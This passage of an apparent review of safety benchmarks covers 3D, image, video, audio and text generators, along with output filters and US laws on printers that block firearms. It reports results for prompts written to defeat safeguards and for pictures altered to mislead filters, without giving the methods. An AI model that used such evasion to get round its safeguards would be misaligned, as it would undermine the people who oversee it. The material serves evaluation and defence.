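This gives 0.29 for harmful cues on Trellis-1 and only 0.08 for functional cues on VAST-3D, so two people would often disagree about whether a shape could work. VAST-3D's shapes are similar in quality, but that probably explains only part of its lower values, because the spread of ratings narrowed from 0.97 to 0.68 for harmful cues but barely changed for functional cues (0.70 and 0.64).

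The automatic scores tend to rank shapes as people do, but with many exceptions. Noisy human ratings lower the correlations, so the judges may be somewhat better than the table suggests. For harmful cues, the two judges combined matched human ratings less closely than Qwen alone. The correlations compare only shapes from the same generator, so they can't show whether the judges rank the six generators correctly.

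#### Faults that a judge can see

In a second check, the researchers took 12 shapes with the highest scores, four from each class, and damaged them in two stages. They made replicas look more like toys, and for the other shapes they removed or blocked a feature that made the object dangerous. The average harm score fell from 4.68 to 4.37 after mild damage and to 3.19 after severe damage, and human scores also fell. This shows that the judges respond to specific features as well as to the general outline.

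Severely damaged objects still scored 3.19, about the same as an ordinary, undamaged output in the main test, although the damage was supposed to leave them unfit for their purpose. Either a typical generated shape is about as useless as a deliberately broken one, or the judges score broken shapes too highly, but the check doesn't show which. It also covered only faults visible from outside, so it didn't test for problems such as a blocked internal channel or a part slightly too large for its socket.

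*3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability more severely, using harmless objects such as game vehicles. Twelve vision-language models judged whether each object had particular defects, including missing, fused or incomplete parts. For shape defects, in cases where two expert artists agreed with each other, the best model's agreement with people was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For fused or incomplete parts, the models found an average of 39% of the real defects, and only 27% of the defects they reported were real.

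Neither of Liu and colleagues' judges was among the twelve, but related models scored 0.25 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and 0.16 (Qwen 3.5). Zhao and colleagues later added the newer GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.30 on a larger set of objects, where the next best model scored 0.22. Scores are therefore improving slowly as judges get better. The task itself is part of the difficulty, since the experts agreed only moderately on which parts were fused or incomplete.

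The choice of judge also affected which generator looked better. People found significant differences between two versions of a generator on six of the nine defects. GPT-5.4 favoured the same version as people did on five of those six, and Mistral Small did so on none. The gaps between neighbouring generators in the study by Liu and colleagues are small enough that a different judge could well rank those generators in a different order.

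### Ten printed objects

Pictures can't show whether an object works, so Liu and colleagues printed ten of the shapes: four direct hazards, four components and two replicas. In simple tests, the direct hazards could cause injury. One of the components, a key, fitted its lock but was too weak to turn it. It was still accurate enough to serve as a pattern for a working copy, which is the risk that the component class is meant to capture. Legal and ethical limits ruled out full tests of two other components, so the researchers mostly measured them. They describe the replicas as nearly indistinguishable from real guns in poor light, but this seems to be their own impression and not the result of a test with observers.

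This study shows that at least a few generated shapes can be made into usable objects without any design skill, which no score can show. The study can't show how often this happens, because all ten objects came from the highest-scoring outputs of VAST-3D, the generator with the highest harm scores, and so represent close to the worst case.

The study also can't show that the scores predict usability, because the researchers didn't print low-scoring shapes. If half of the shapes with a score of 2 had worked just as well, the rubric would be nearly worthless, and the study would not have revealed it. A random sample across the whole range of scores, tested by people who didn't know the scores, would be much stronger evidence. Harmless parts that need similar precision, such as brackets and clips, could stand in for the restricted ones.

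The measurements support a weaker claim than the paper makes. Because generated meshes have no real-world size, the researchers took the scale from the real objects, which guarantees some of the agreement. The paper calls the fine details highly accurate, but three of the ten objects had a measured feature that was off by about a quarter. An error that large may not matter in a replica, but it could stop a component from working. The researchers also used only one type of printer and one ordinary material, so the study doesn't show what better equipment could achieve.

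### Generating a shape or downloading one

A person who wants a dangerous shape may not need a generator, since websites already offer millions of 3D models. Liu and colleagues searched three large sites for their 83 seed objects and found a model of the same general type for 71 (85.5%), but a close match to the specific object for only 35 (42.2%). Most of the close matches were standard items or famous guns. Keys for a particular lock and devices built for crime were much harder to find. Getting models from these sites can also be difficult because one site blocks searches for certain gun brands, some sellers charge for their files, and moderators remove models that break the rules.

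The generators, by contrast, returned a shape for 99.72% of requests. The paper uses this comparison to argue that an attacker with a generator no longer depends on what other people have chosen to model and share. That is probably true for unusual objects, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 42.2% counts close matches and the 99.72% counts any shape, including failed ones. A downloaded design may also have the advantage that other people have printed it and found that it works.

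A fair comparison would hold the generated shapes to the same standard as the downloaded ones, counting only those that closely match the specific object. The generators' advantage would then shrink, perhaps most for objects that are rarely available to download, where it matters most. A key for a particular lock is one such object, and keys are among the objects that the generators reproduce less well.

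## Testing filters for dangerous shapes

The commercial services that Liu and colleagues tested accepted nearly every picture of a dangerous object, so a filter trained to recognise such objects is an obvious remedy. Filters need a different kind of benchmark from generators, one that supplies items with known labels and measures how often the filter's decisions match them.

The test set needs three kinds of items. Harmful items measure recall. Ordinary items, such as chairs and vases, show how often the filter would interrupt most users. Hard negatives, such as toy guns and rings with several finger holes, show whether the filter can tell a dangerous object from a harmless one with a similar outline. Each kind needs its own score. If 5% of the harmless items are hard negatives, a filter that flags all of them and no other harmless items has an overall false-positive rate of just 5%.

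### High accuracy on a few objects

Researchers at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo built two early datasets for filters inside 3D printers. In *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) sorted 30 models from Thingiverse into ten classes. Four classes were guns or gun parts, and the other six included toy guns, horses and cups. The team turned the models in steps of 15 degrees, projected them onto three planes, and added rotated and mirrored copies. This produced 61,340 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels. A small neural network classified them with 98.16% accuracy.

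That figure is poor evidence of how the network would handle a gun that wasn't in its training images. The images show only 30 objects, averaging about 2,000 images each. The paper describes splitting the images into training and test sets, but doesn't mention reserving any objects for the test. If the same objects appeared in both sets, the network could score well by memorising 30 outlines. The researchers also removed images that people couldn't recognise, which made the test easier.

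The companion dataset, *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), has 62,200 larger images of 22 models. The researchers drew them from G-code, the list of movements a printer follows, so this kind of filter could check a job before printing starts. Accuracy was 92.1% with one projection of the object and 93.6% with three. The researchers split the images at random within each class, so the test images again showed objects from the training set.

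*C3PO* also simulates a printer that can't read the G-code and must identify the object from camera images taken during printing, one for every five layers. The best version identified the right class for 78.4% of the sequences, but it needed an average of 71 images. A full sequence has about 100, so roughly 70% of the object would already be printed. When the network classified the object after about 40 images, accuracy fell below 50%.

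These accuracy figures also count all mistakes equally. Calling a pistol a revolver counts as much as calling a toy gun a pistol, even though a filter should block both pistols and revolvers. A better test would report recall and false positives separately and use objects that are entirely absent from the training data. *C3PO* states that building a robust system "remains a tough task" because 3D models are so varied.

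### Filtering the input pictures

Liu and colleagues tested safeguards on the uploaded picture, inside the generator, and on the finished shape. For the picture tests, they used 759 harmful images from their own benchmark, leaving out toy and science-fiction guns, and 1,376 harmless ones. The harmless set mixed hard negatives with everyday objects from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The team tried four existing moderation tools and a classifier they made by fine-tuning SigLIP2, a general image model.

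| Filter | Recall | False positives on hard negatives | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Detector | 0% | 0% | 0.000 | 64.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 1.3% | 5.9% | 0.026 | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 3.9% | 6.7% | 0.063 | 58.4% |
| Q16 | 27.3% | 20.1% | 0.365 | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuned SigLIP2 | 87.0% | 7.4% | 0.887 | 92.1% |

The existing tools mostly detect nudity and gore, which a clean product photograph of a weapon doesn't contain. NSFW Detector caught no harmful images, but its accuracy was still 64% because about 64% of the images were harmless. Two of the four tools flagged hard negatives (harmless look-alikes) more often than harmful images. Q16 had the highest recall, but it flagged hard negatives almost as often as harmful images.

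The fine-tuned classifier did far better. Its precision follows from its F1 and its recall $R$:

$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.887 \times 0.870}{1.740 - 0.887} \approx 0.90$.

About 90% of the images it flagged were harmful. Given the mix of harmful and harmless images, that implies it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones.

Some of this success may not carry over to new objects. Most of the harmful images are variants of a much smaller number of seed pictures, and the paper doesn't mention keeping all the variants of a seed on the same side of the split. If variants of the same seed fell on both sides, the classifier had the same advantage as the networks from 2018. Its success rate also fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 on pictures of components that the researchers had altered to mislead it.

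### Retraining the generator

People can run open models without any external filter, so Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the generator's ability to produce dangerous shapes. They trained it to produce a plain cube whenever the input showed a dangerous object. The training data paired 4,800 views of 200 dangerous shapes with the cube. It also included 6,000 views of 250 harmless objects, to preserve the model's ability to generate harmless ones.

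The researchers measured those skills with a version of F1 that compares surfaces. Precision is the share of points on the generated surface that lie within a small distance of the correct shape, and recall is the share of points on the correct shape that lie within that distance of the generated surface. An extra lump on a mug lowers precision, and a missing handle lowers recall.

Hunyuan3D-2 became much safer in the first 2,500 training steps, but its quality on harmless inputs collapsed, perhaps because it had learned to simplify nearly everything. A test of safety alone at that stage would have missed this failure. With more training, the model recovered much of its ordinary ability while still suppressing dangerous shapes, and the balance between safety and quality settled between 10,000 and 15,000 steps. Even the later versions were less reliable when the input picture disguised the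 object.

The method failed on the two Trellis models, which first build a coarse structure and then add detail. Retraining the detail stage had no effect, presumably because the overall shape was already set. After even moderate retraining of the coarse stage, harmless objects came out in fragments. No tested setting both improved safety and preserved ordinary use.

The safety score could underrate how much the method reduces danger. A vision-language model checked whether the output was a cube, so a weapon that came out as useless fragments would count as a failure of the safeguard. A cube is also a poor response to a false alarm, because somebody who uploads a toy gets a cube with no explanation.

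### Checking the finished shape

An output filter can examine the generated shape, even when the input picture looks harmless. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on 500 generated shapes that had scored above 4 for harmful cues, 200 hard negatives and 800 ordinary objects from Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D models.

They compared six ways of describing a shape to a classifier, two of which used hand-made features. The first was a short list of measurements, including volume, surface area and how much of its convex hull (the tightest wrapping without dents) the shape fills. The second, called D2, picks 1,024 random points on the surface and measures the distances between all 523,776 pairs. A histogram records the share of distances in each of about 64 ranges. A long, thin object has more large distances than a ball of the same volume, and turning the object doesn't change the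 histogram.

The other four descriptions were learned. PointNet, a neural network, learns from points on the surface, and MeshCNN learns from the edges of the mesh. The last two reuse the pretrained shape encoders of the 3D generators TripoSG and Hunyuan3D-2.

The TripoSG encoder had the best overall accuracy, above 85%, while the Hunyuan3D-2 encoder missed many harmful shapes. The hand-made features did about as well as PointNet and MeshCNN, which the researchers had trained from scratch. On hard negatives, however, the TripoSG encoder was right only 67.3% of the time, compared with 87.6% for D2. These 200 objects are all harmless, so TripoSG raised about 65 false alarms and D2 about 25.

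D2's advantage on hard negatives may come partly from flagging fewer shapes of every kind, so it doesn't show that D2 is the better filter. A filter that flags nothing would score 100% on hard negatives. A fair comparison would set both filters to the same recall and then count their false alarms.

The choice of objects may also explain the TripoSG result. The harmful shapes and the hard negatives came from generators, but people made or scanned most of the objects in Objaverse. A classifier could separate harmful shapes from ordinary ones partly by detecting the smooth surfaces and small flaws typical of generated meshes. It would then do well on Objaverse and badly on generated toys, as the TripoSG filter does. Testing the filter on ordinary objects from the same generators would show whether it relies on these features.

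The harmful examples were also unusually clear. The average output of the six generators scored well below the cut-off of 4, so the test leaves out most of the ambiguous shapes a filter would have to classify. Vision-language models assigned those scores, so the filter is learning to reproduce judgments of uncertain accuracy.

### From the benchmark to a million requests

Liu and colleagues then combined the picture filter, the retrained Hunyuan3D-2 and the TripoSG shape filter. The harmful inputs included original, disguised and deliberately altered pictures. The table's last two columns apply the measured rates to a million requests, assuming 100 are harmful.

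| Safeguards in use | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture filter | About 30% | About 4% | 70 | 40,000 |
| Picture filter and retrained generator | Under 5% | About 11% | Over 95 | 110,000 |
| All three | Under 1% | About 11% | Over 99 | 110,000 |

Without the retrained generator, the two filters together let about 6% of harmful requests through.

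The paper gives a false-positive rate of 11% both after retraining and for the whole pipeline, as if the shape filter added no false positives. This is odd, because the filter wrongly flagged about a third of the hard negatives in its own test. Either the harmless inputs in the combined test were mostly easy, or the 11% leaves out the last stage.

The full pipeline looks excellent if we count only harmful requests. But it would block about 1,100 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. The share of blocked requests that are harmful is

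$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) f}$,

where $\pi$ is the share of all requests that are harmful, $R$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. With $\pi = 0.0001$, $R = 0.99$ and $f = 0.11$, the result is about 0.09%. The fine-tuned picture classifier reached 90% precision partly because more than a third of its test images were harmful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision in this traffic would be about 0.2%.

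For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The shape test, which had 1,000 harmless items, was too small to show that a filter is this good. Even with no false positives, researchers would need about 30,000 harmless items to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%.

The rate of 100 harmful requests in a million is only an illustration. If 1% of requests were harmful, one blocked request in 12 would be harmful, and the pipeline would be much easier to justify. The burden also depends on what happens to flagged requests. Checking 110,000 requests by hand, at half a minute each, would take more than 900 hours.

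The harmless requests in real traffic could also be easier or harder than those in the benchmark. A furniture designer rarely uploads anything that looks like a gun, while a game studio may regularly upload fantasy weapons. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of ordinary objects and 33% of hard negatives. If hard negatives make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 5.3%, but if they make up 20%, the rate is 10.6%. A service could measure this by running the filter on its own traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything and having people check a sample of what it flags.

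Harmful requests are harder to sample because they are rare, and the people who make them may change their behaviour once a filter is in place. Someone whose first picture is blocked can try another, so a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests will probably stop a smaller share of the people making them.

### What the law asks of 3D printers

Some American states want to put the filter in the printer, where it would also catch designs that people had downloaded or drawn themselves. New York acted first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May 2026, according to the trade report *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Printers sold in the state will need technology that prevents the unlicensed production of firearms and their parts. A state task force will recommend the detailed rules, according to the Governor of New York's *Keeping New Yorkers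 Safe*. The requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the experts find that the technology isn't ready, according to Lieb's *N.Y. bill would require 3-D printers to be sold with tech*. Neither the governor's announcement nor the New York State Assembly's summary of the bill includes an accuracy figure or a test procedure.

California's governor signed a similar law, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private standards body. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for firearm-blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish rules with minimum performance standards. The ban begins a year after that. If ASTM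 published just before the cut-off of 1 July 2029, the ban might not start until 2032. If ASTM has published nothing by the cut-off, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect.

The signed law sets no accuracy figure and no test procedure. The June 2026 version required standards for acceptable false-positive and false-negative rates, and minimum standards for developers' own tests, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). That version left the numbers to the Department of Justice. The final text doesn't require the department to set a limit on false positives, though it allows one.

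Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* also mentions a parallel bill in Washington State but does not describe any accuracy standard in it. Colorado's new law instead targets people who knowingly print working guns or components, according to Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*, so there is no filter to test.

#### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

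The main technical objection is that many gun components look like ordinary mechanical parts. Thubron reports that makers therefore consider false positives inevitable. The results on hard negatives support this view, although those objects were mostly toys, rings and the like rather than brackets and tubes. Even at a 1% false positive rate, someone who printed 100 different harmless files would get one wrong refusal on average.

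But Everytown for Gun Safety, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that the technology already exists, and an expert quoted by Lieb calls geometric search "mature". The search would compare each design with a library of known firearm parts and reject close matches. This is easier than the task Liu and colleagues gave their classifiers, because the program doesn't have to recognise danger in an unfamiliar shape. It could work well for popular designs that people download unchanged.

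But a mature search method doesn't guarantee an accurate filter. Someone has to choose how similar a design must be to a known one before the printer refuses it, and a looser threshold catches more modified designs but also blocks more ordinary parts. A library also can't contain a shape that a generator has just made from a photograph. The June version required filters to detect modified copies of known files and to receive regular updates, which would have helped with new designs once they were in circulation.

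Opponents also argue that determined criminals will evade the filter or buy their printers elsewhere, as the California Rifle & Pistol Association told the committee. The June version partly addressed this by calling for a substantial reduction in evasion and barring any rule that required perfect detection. A substantial reduction is a reasonable aim for a safety measure, but without a number to define "substantial", nobody can tell whether a filter has achieved it.

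Other critics worry that users could lose control of their machines and designs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the bill could threaten open-source printer software and push file inspection onto remote servers, Thubron reports. The signed law drops an earlier provision that would have made it a crime to disable the filter to make guns. It doesn't settle where files should be inspected.

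#### What a test standard would need

ASTM or the states would first have to decide which objects count as harmful. The California law covers firearms and devices that convert guns to automatic fire, but not knuckle dusters, keys or card skimmers. A replica that can't fire is not a firearm under the law's definition, so it would be a hard negative in a test for California's printers, whereas the benchmark by Liu and colleagues treats a realistic replica as a harmful item that the filter should flag.

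A useful standard would set a minimum recall for known designs and another for designs missing from the filter's library. It would limit false positives separately for ordinary print jobs and for mechanical parts that resemble gun components. An independent laboratory should keep the test files secret, because manufacturers could otherwise add them to their libraries. California's law allows the state to accept manufacturers' own certification, which would be weak evidence if each company chose its own test files.

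Such a laboratory would need real gun files. California's law exempts people from one of the state's civil liability rules if they share these files solely to develop or test blocking technology. New York's law makes it a crime to unlawfully possess or distribute them, so a laboratory working in both states would need to check that its test set is lawful in each.

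## How these benchmarks compare with those for text

Language models have far more safety benchmarks than image, video, audio or 3D generators. Outside organisations also run some of these language benchmarks on many developers' models and publish the scores, which is still rare for the other generators.

### Counting the tests

The main counts of safety evaluations by output type come from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), who collected all the evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 75% tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. Of the 83 that dealt with how systems portray groups of people, 60 covered only text.

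A follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), systematically searched for work published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and found more than 200 evaluations. Again, four tested audio and none tested video. This is weak confirmation of the earlier figures, because largely the same team did both reviews and the second ended only two months after the first.

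Both reviews counted an evaluation only if someone had applied it to a generative system. Tests for harmful video already existed, but researchers had used them on video that wasn't AI-generated. Neither review had a category for 3D.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, still cites the figure of more than 200. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks but stopped when further ones showed no new patterns. That is a good way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but not how common each kind is.

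Coverage outside text has grown. Video had no tests in 2023 and now has at least four, including *T2VSafetyBench* and *SafeGen-Bench*, and 3D has its first few. But coverage of text has grown too. A May 2026 review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 benchmarks just for agents, which are mostly language models that use tools. If the number of text tests had doubled from 150 to 300, the other media would have needed 50 new tests to keep their quarter of the total. The gap has narrowed in that developers of video and 3D generators now have tests to use, but it is unknown whether text's share of the total has fallen.

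### Two benchmarks for text

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) contains 510 harmful requests, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. A language model trained for the purpose judges whether each answer carries out the request. For copyright requests, a program instead checks whether the answer reproduces the protected text. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

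Other researchers still use the set. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a study of safety filters from August 2026, takes two of its four text-only tests from HarmBench. It is also one of the five tests in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a public scoreboard from a research centre at Stanford University. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores from the October 2025 release, where 1 is the best possible:

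| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

XSTest is an over-refusal test that also includes some harmful questions. The scoreboard runs it on the same models as HarmBench, so readers can see that GPT-5 did not get its high HarmBench score by refusing everything.

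The average is less useful for telling models apart. The best and worst models differ by 0.58 on HarmBench but by only 0.14 on the average, because nearly every model scores close to the maximum on the other tests. Scores still vary widely on a second Stanford test, with eight models from eight developers scoring between 0.40 and 0.93 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

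AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed tests for AI hardware. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories of harm, and MLCommons later added French prompts. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, but MLCommons keeps the other half secret for official tests. Several models together judge the responses.

The grades depend mostly on how a system's rate of bad answers compares with that of reference models. A system earns a "good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. The top grade requires a rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 bad answers to 12,000 prompts. The judge must therefore be very accurate, because no system could earn the top grade if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers. The test set must also be large. If a video generator produced nothing harmful for the 689 prompts used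 in *T2VSafetyBench*, its true unsafe rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

### The benchmarks side by side

| Medium | Benchmark | Test set | Models tested | Judge | Human check of the judge | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | HarmBench | 510 requests | 33, including defences | Trained language model | Yes | None |
| Text | AILuminate 1.0 | 24,000 prompts | More than ten at launch | Several models together | Yes | None |
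| Image | *FVH-Bench* | 669 prompts | 11 | Three vision-language models | 300 images | None for the generators |
| Image | *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* | 1,184 prompts | 7 | Image classifier | 400 images | 50 prompts, used to count garbled images |
| Video | *T2VSafetyBench* | 5,151 prompts, 689 used | 9 | GPT-4o | 60 volunteers | None |
| Video | *SafeGen-Bench* | 392 picture-prompt pairs | 5 | GPT-4o | None reported | None |
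| Sound | *TTA-Bench* | 300 prompts | 10 | People | Not needed | None |
| 3D | Liu and colleagues | 1,057 pictures | 6 | Two vision-language models | 240 shapes | Toy and science-fiction guns |
| 3D | *3DEditSafe* | 30 prompt-scene pairs | 1 editor | CLIP similarity | None reported | 10 pairs, no unsafe rates reported |

In some respects, the non-text benchmarks in this table match or surpass those for text. *T2VSafetyBench* has ten times as many prompts as HarmBench, and several non-text benchmarks compared their judges with people. None of the video, sound or 3D benchmarks in the table measures how often a generator refuses harmless requests. HarmBench and AILuminate also lack harmless controls, but XSTest measures such refusals for text, and *OVERT* does so for images.

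The larger difference is in how the benchmarks are used after publication. Stanford keeps running HarmBench, so scores exist for models released long after the benchmark. I2P and T2ISafety are the most reused of the non-text benchmarks, but researchers often use different parts of them or score them with different judges. Developers also write their own tests, as in the card for OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5, so their results can't be compared with a competitor's.

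Even for text, few safety benchmarks are used regularly. Stanford CRFM cites a finding by Röttger and colleagues that, by March 2024, only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had featured in evaluations of leading models.

Most of the non-text benchmarks are also in English. Exceptions include the Chinese versions of 30 image prompts and the Chinese posts that Chen and colleagues gave to text-to-speech systems. AudioSafetyBench covers 17 languages, but it tests judges, not generators.

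### Text and images in one study

In January 2026, one team tested language models and image generators together. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, gave five language models more than 1,000 prompts from five existing text benchmarks. They also tested the models on questions about pictures, in 18 languages, and against government rules. A moderation model, Qwen3Guard, judged most of the text answers. These are the safe rates on the standard text benchmarks and on prompts written to defeat safeguards:

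| Model | Standard prompts | Prompts written to defeat safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

The report describes Grok 4.1 Fast as last or near-last on every measure, but the model ranked second when the prompts were written to defeat safeguards. A high score on a standard text benchmark is evidently a poor predictor of how a model responds to users who try to get around its safeguards.

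For images, the team tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 with 315 prompts from *T2ISafety*, using that benchmark's own judge. They kept only prompts with toxic wording and left out identity documents and the fairness tests. Both generators refused about 21% of requests. The report's main text gives safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5, but its summary gives 60% and 47.9% for what appears to be the same test.

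It is also unclear whether the 52% safe rate includes refusals. The report's definition counts refusals as safe, which would mean that 48% of requests produced a harmful image. But the chart shows refusals and safe images as separate parts of one bar, and if the 52% excludes refusals, only about 27% of requests produced a harmful image. The ranking of the two generators is more certain than either figure, because Nano Banana Pro leads by about 12 points in both versions and the margin of error with 315 prompts is roughly 8 points.

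#### When refusing a request lowers the safety score

In the test with filter-evading prompts, the safe rate definitely does not count refusals as safe. The report gives 54.0% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.7% for Seedream 4.5, a nearly threefold difference. Seedream's rate is lower partly because it refused many of these requests, and each refusal reduced its score. If every request that did not produce a harmful image counts as safe, as in the text tests, the rates are 72.3% and 61.7%.

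The ranking also differs by category. On the harder of two sets of filter-evading prompts, Seedream produced fewer harmful images than Nano Banana Pro for nudity (12% against 25%) and violence (19% against 25%). It did much worse on hate (84% against 33%), which accounts for its worse average. A company that wanted to avoid nudity and violence might reasonably prefer Seedream, even though the report ranks it second.

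The report's third image test is based on Chinese rules for generative AI. Nano Banana Pro produced prohibited images for 28.0% of requests and Seedream for 32.5%. Every prompt in this test represented a risk, so the test could not measure over-refusal, although Ma and colleagues say that low refusal rates show the gap is not due to over-refusal.

#### What the image scores can be compared with

The two generators took the same test, so their scores can be compared with each other. Comparing them with the language models' scores is much less informative. The gap between 52% and 91.6% is weak evidence that image generators are far less safe, because the prompts came from different benchmarks and different judges scored the outputs. Compliance was also scored under different rules for text and images, and the image generators were not tested in other languages.

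The new figures also do not continue the series of results that *T2ISafety* published for older generators. The judge is the same, but the 315 prompts are a small subset of the 2,669 in *T2ISafety*, chosen for their toxic wording. This choice may lower the safe rate by producing a larger share of harmful images, or raise it by triggering more refusals.

### Why text has more

Rauh and colleagues suggest that much of the gap arose because people adopted language models quickly and widely, so researchers studied their risks first. Researchers had not concluded that sound or video was safer. Nor were the generators too weak to need testing, since convincing synthetic voices and music already existed. The growth of video testing since 2024 fits this explanation, because the tests followed the generators. The explanation doesn't account for why the newer tests are often small and rarely reused,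 but four other causes might.

#### The cost of generating outputs

Generating a video takes much more computation than generating a paragraph of text, and Miao and colleagues used only part of their prompt set because of the cost. Ma and colleagues chose not to create new attack images for their vision-language tests because the process is too slow and gives unstable results.

Cost is becoming a weaker explanation, though, and it accounts for small samples better than for missing benchmarks. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) collected 32,592 clips with both picture and sound from four generators, and GenSAGA-3D contains 9,307 meshes. Text researchers also limit their samples. Ma and colleagues took only 100 prompts from each of three text benchmarks, one of which has about 58,000.

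#### Weak judges

A benchmark without a good automatic judge needs human annotators, which limits its size. The annotators for *TTA-Bench* would have struggled to judge clips for many more than its 300 prompts. *OmniGuard* (2025), a filter for several media, describes audio safeguards as "largely unexplored".

General models can now judge sound and video, but less reliably than text. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) tested nine multimodal models on offensive content and found that they did better with text than with audio or video. Video gave most of them their worst scores. Three such models judged the clips in *Multi2AV-Safety*, with these unsafe rates:

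| Generator | Qwen | Gemini | Doubao | At least two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 62.6% | 43.2% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 64.6% | 47.2% | 51.8% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 58.0% | 36.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Seedance2 | 48.6% | 28.5% | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| All clips | 58.5% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

Over all the clips, Qwen's rate is 20 points above Gemini's. But all three judges rank Seedance2 safest and MiniMax-H3 second, so the judges are more useful for ranking these generators than for measuring how dangerous each one is. The ranking is also somewhat uncertain, because the number of clips per generator ranges from 5,024 to 11,024, and the clips may not all come from the same prompts.

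A majority vote gives one figure but does not show which judge is right. Weak judges therefore help explain why non-text results are hard to trust. Researchers still published benchmarks, some with judges that nobody had checked.

#### Outputs that researchers cannot release

Researchers can publish harmful prompts for text generators, and most of those for image generators, without the outputs, and other teams can still run the same test. This is harder with image-to-3D models, because the output may be a usable file for a weapon part and the input picture may be enough to make one. If the researchers withhold both, nobody else can rescore the original outputs with a better judge or use the same test to check whether a new generator is safer. The law bars most testers from even trying to generate sexual images of children.

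The danger of releasing files is also only a partial explanation. Over-refusal tests use only harmless requests, so their prompts and outputs can all be public. If that danger were the main obstacle, these tests would be the easiest to build, but video, sound and 3D lack them.

A shared benchmark can also keep its inputs secret. MLCommons keeps half of the AILuminate prompts secret and runs the official tests itself. A trusted laboratory could do the same with restricted 3D inputs, although it would have to handle the files lawfully and other researchers could check less of its work.

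#### Tests borrowed from another medium

Adapting an existing text benchmark is the quickest way to fill a gap, and Rauh and colleagues recommend it as a first step, with warnings. They give the example of Winogender and Winobias, two early test sets that checked whether language models could work out whom a pronoun refers to when a sentence mentions a job. Researchers then used them to measure gender bias in general, and later built image tests on the same link between gender and occupation. Image tests paid much less attention to age, religion, disability and nationality, partly because the original text tests did not cover them.

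Judges borrowed from text benchmarks can cause similar problems, because converting the output into text can add errors as well as lose information. If a captioning program tends to call anyone on a motorcycle a man, a bias test based on its captions will partly measure the program's own bias.

Some harms arise only when media are combined. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of ordinary footage of a military exercise with a soundtrack that describes an invasion. The footage would pass a video test, and the words might pass an audio test as fiction.

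*Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests safety filters on queries from 37 benchmarks, includes a simple check that could expose this weakness. It replaces one part of a query with something empty, such as a blank image or a silent recording. If a filter gives the same verdict on a video request after the video is removed, it may have based that verdict on the words alone. Developers of generator benchmarks could test their judges the same way, by withholding the prompt or the soundtrack and counting how many verdicts change.

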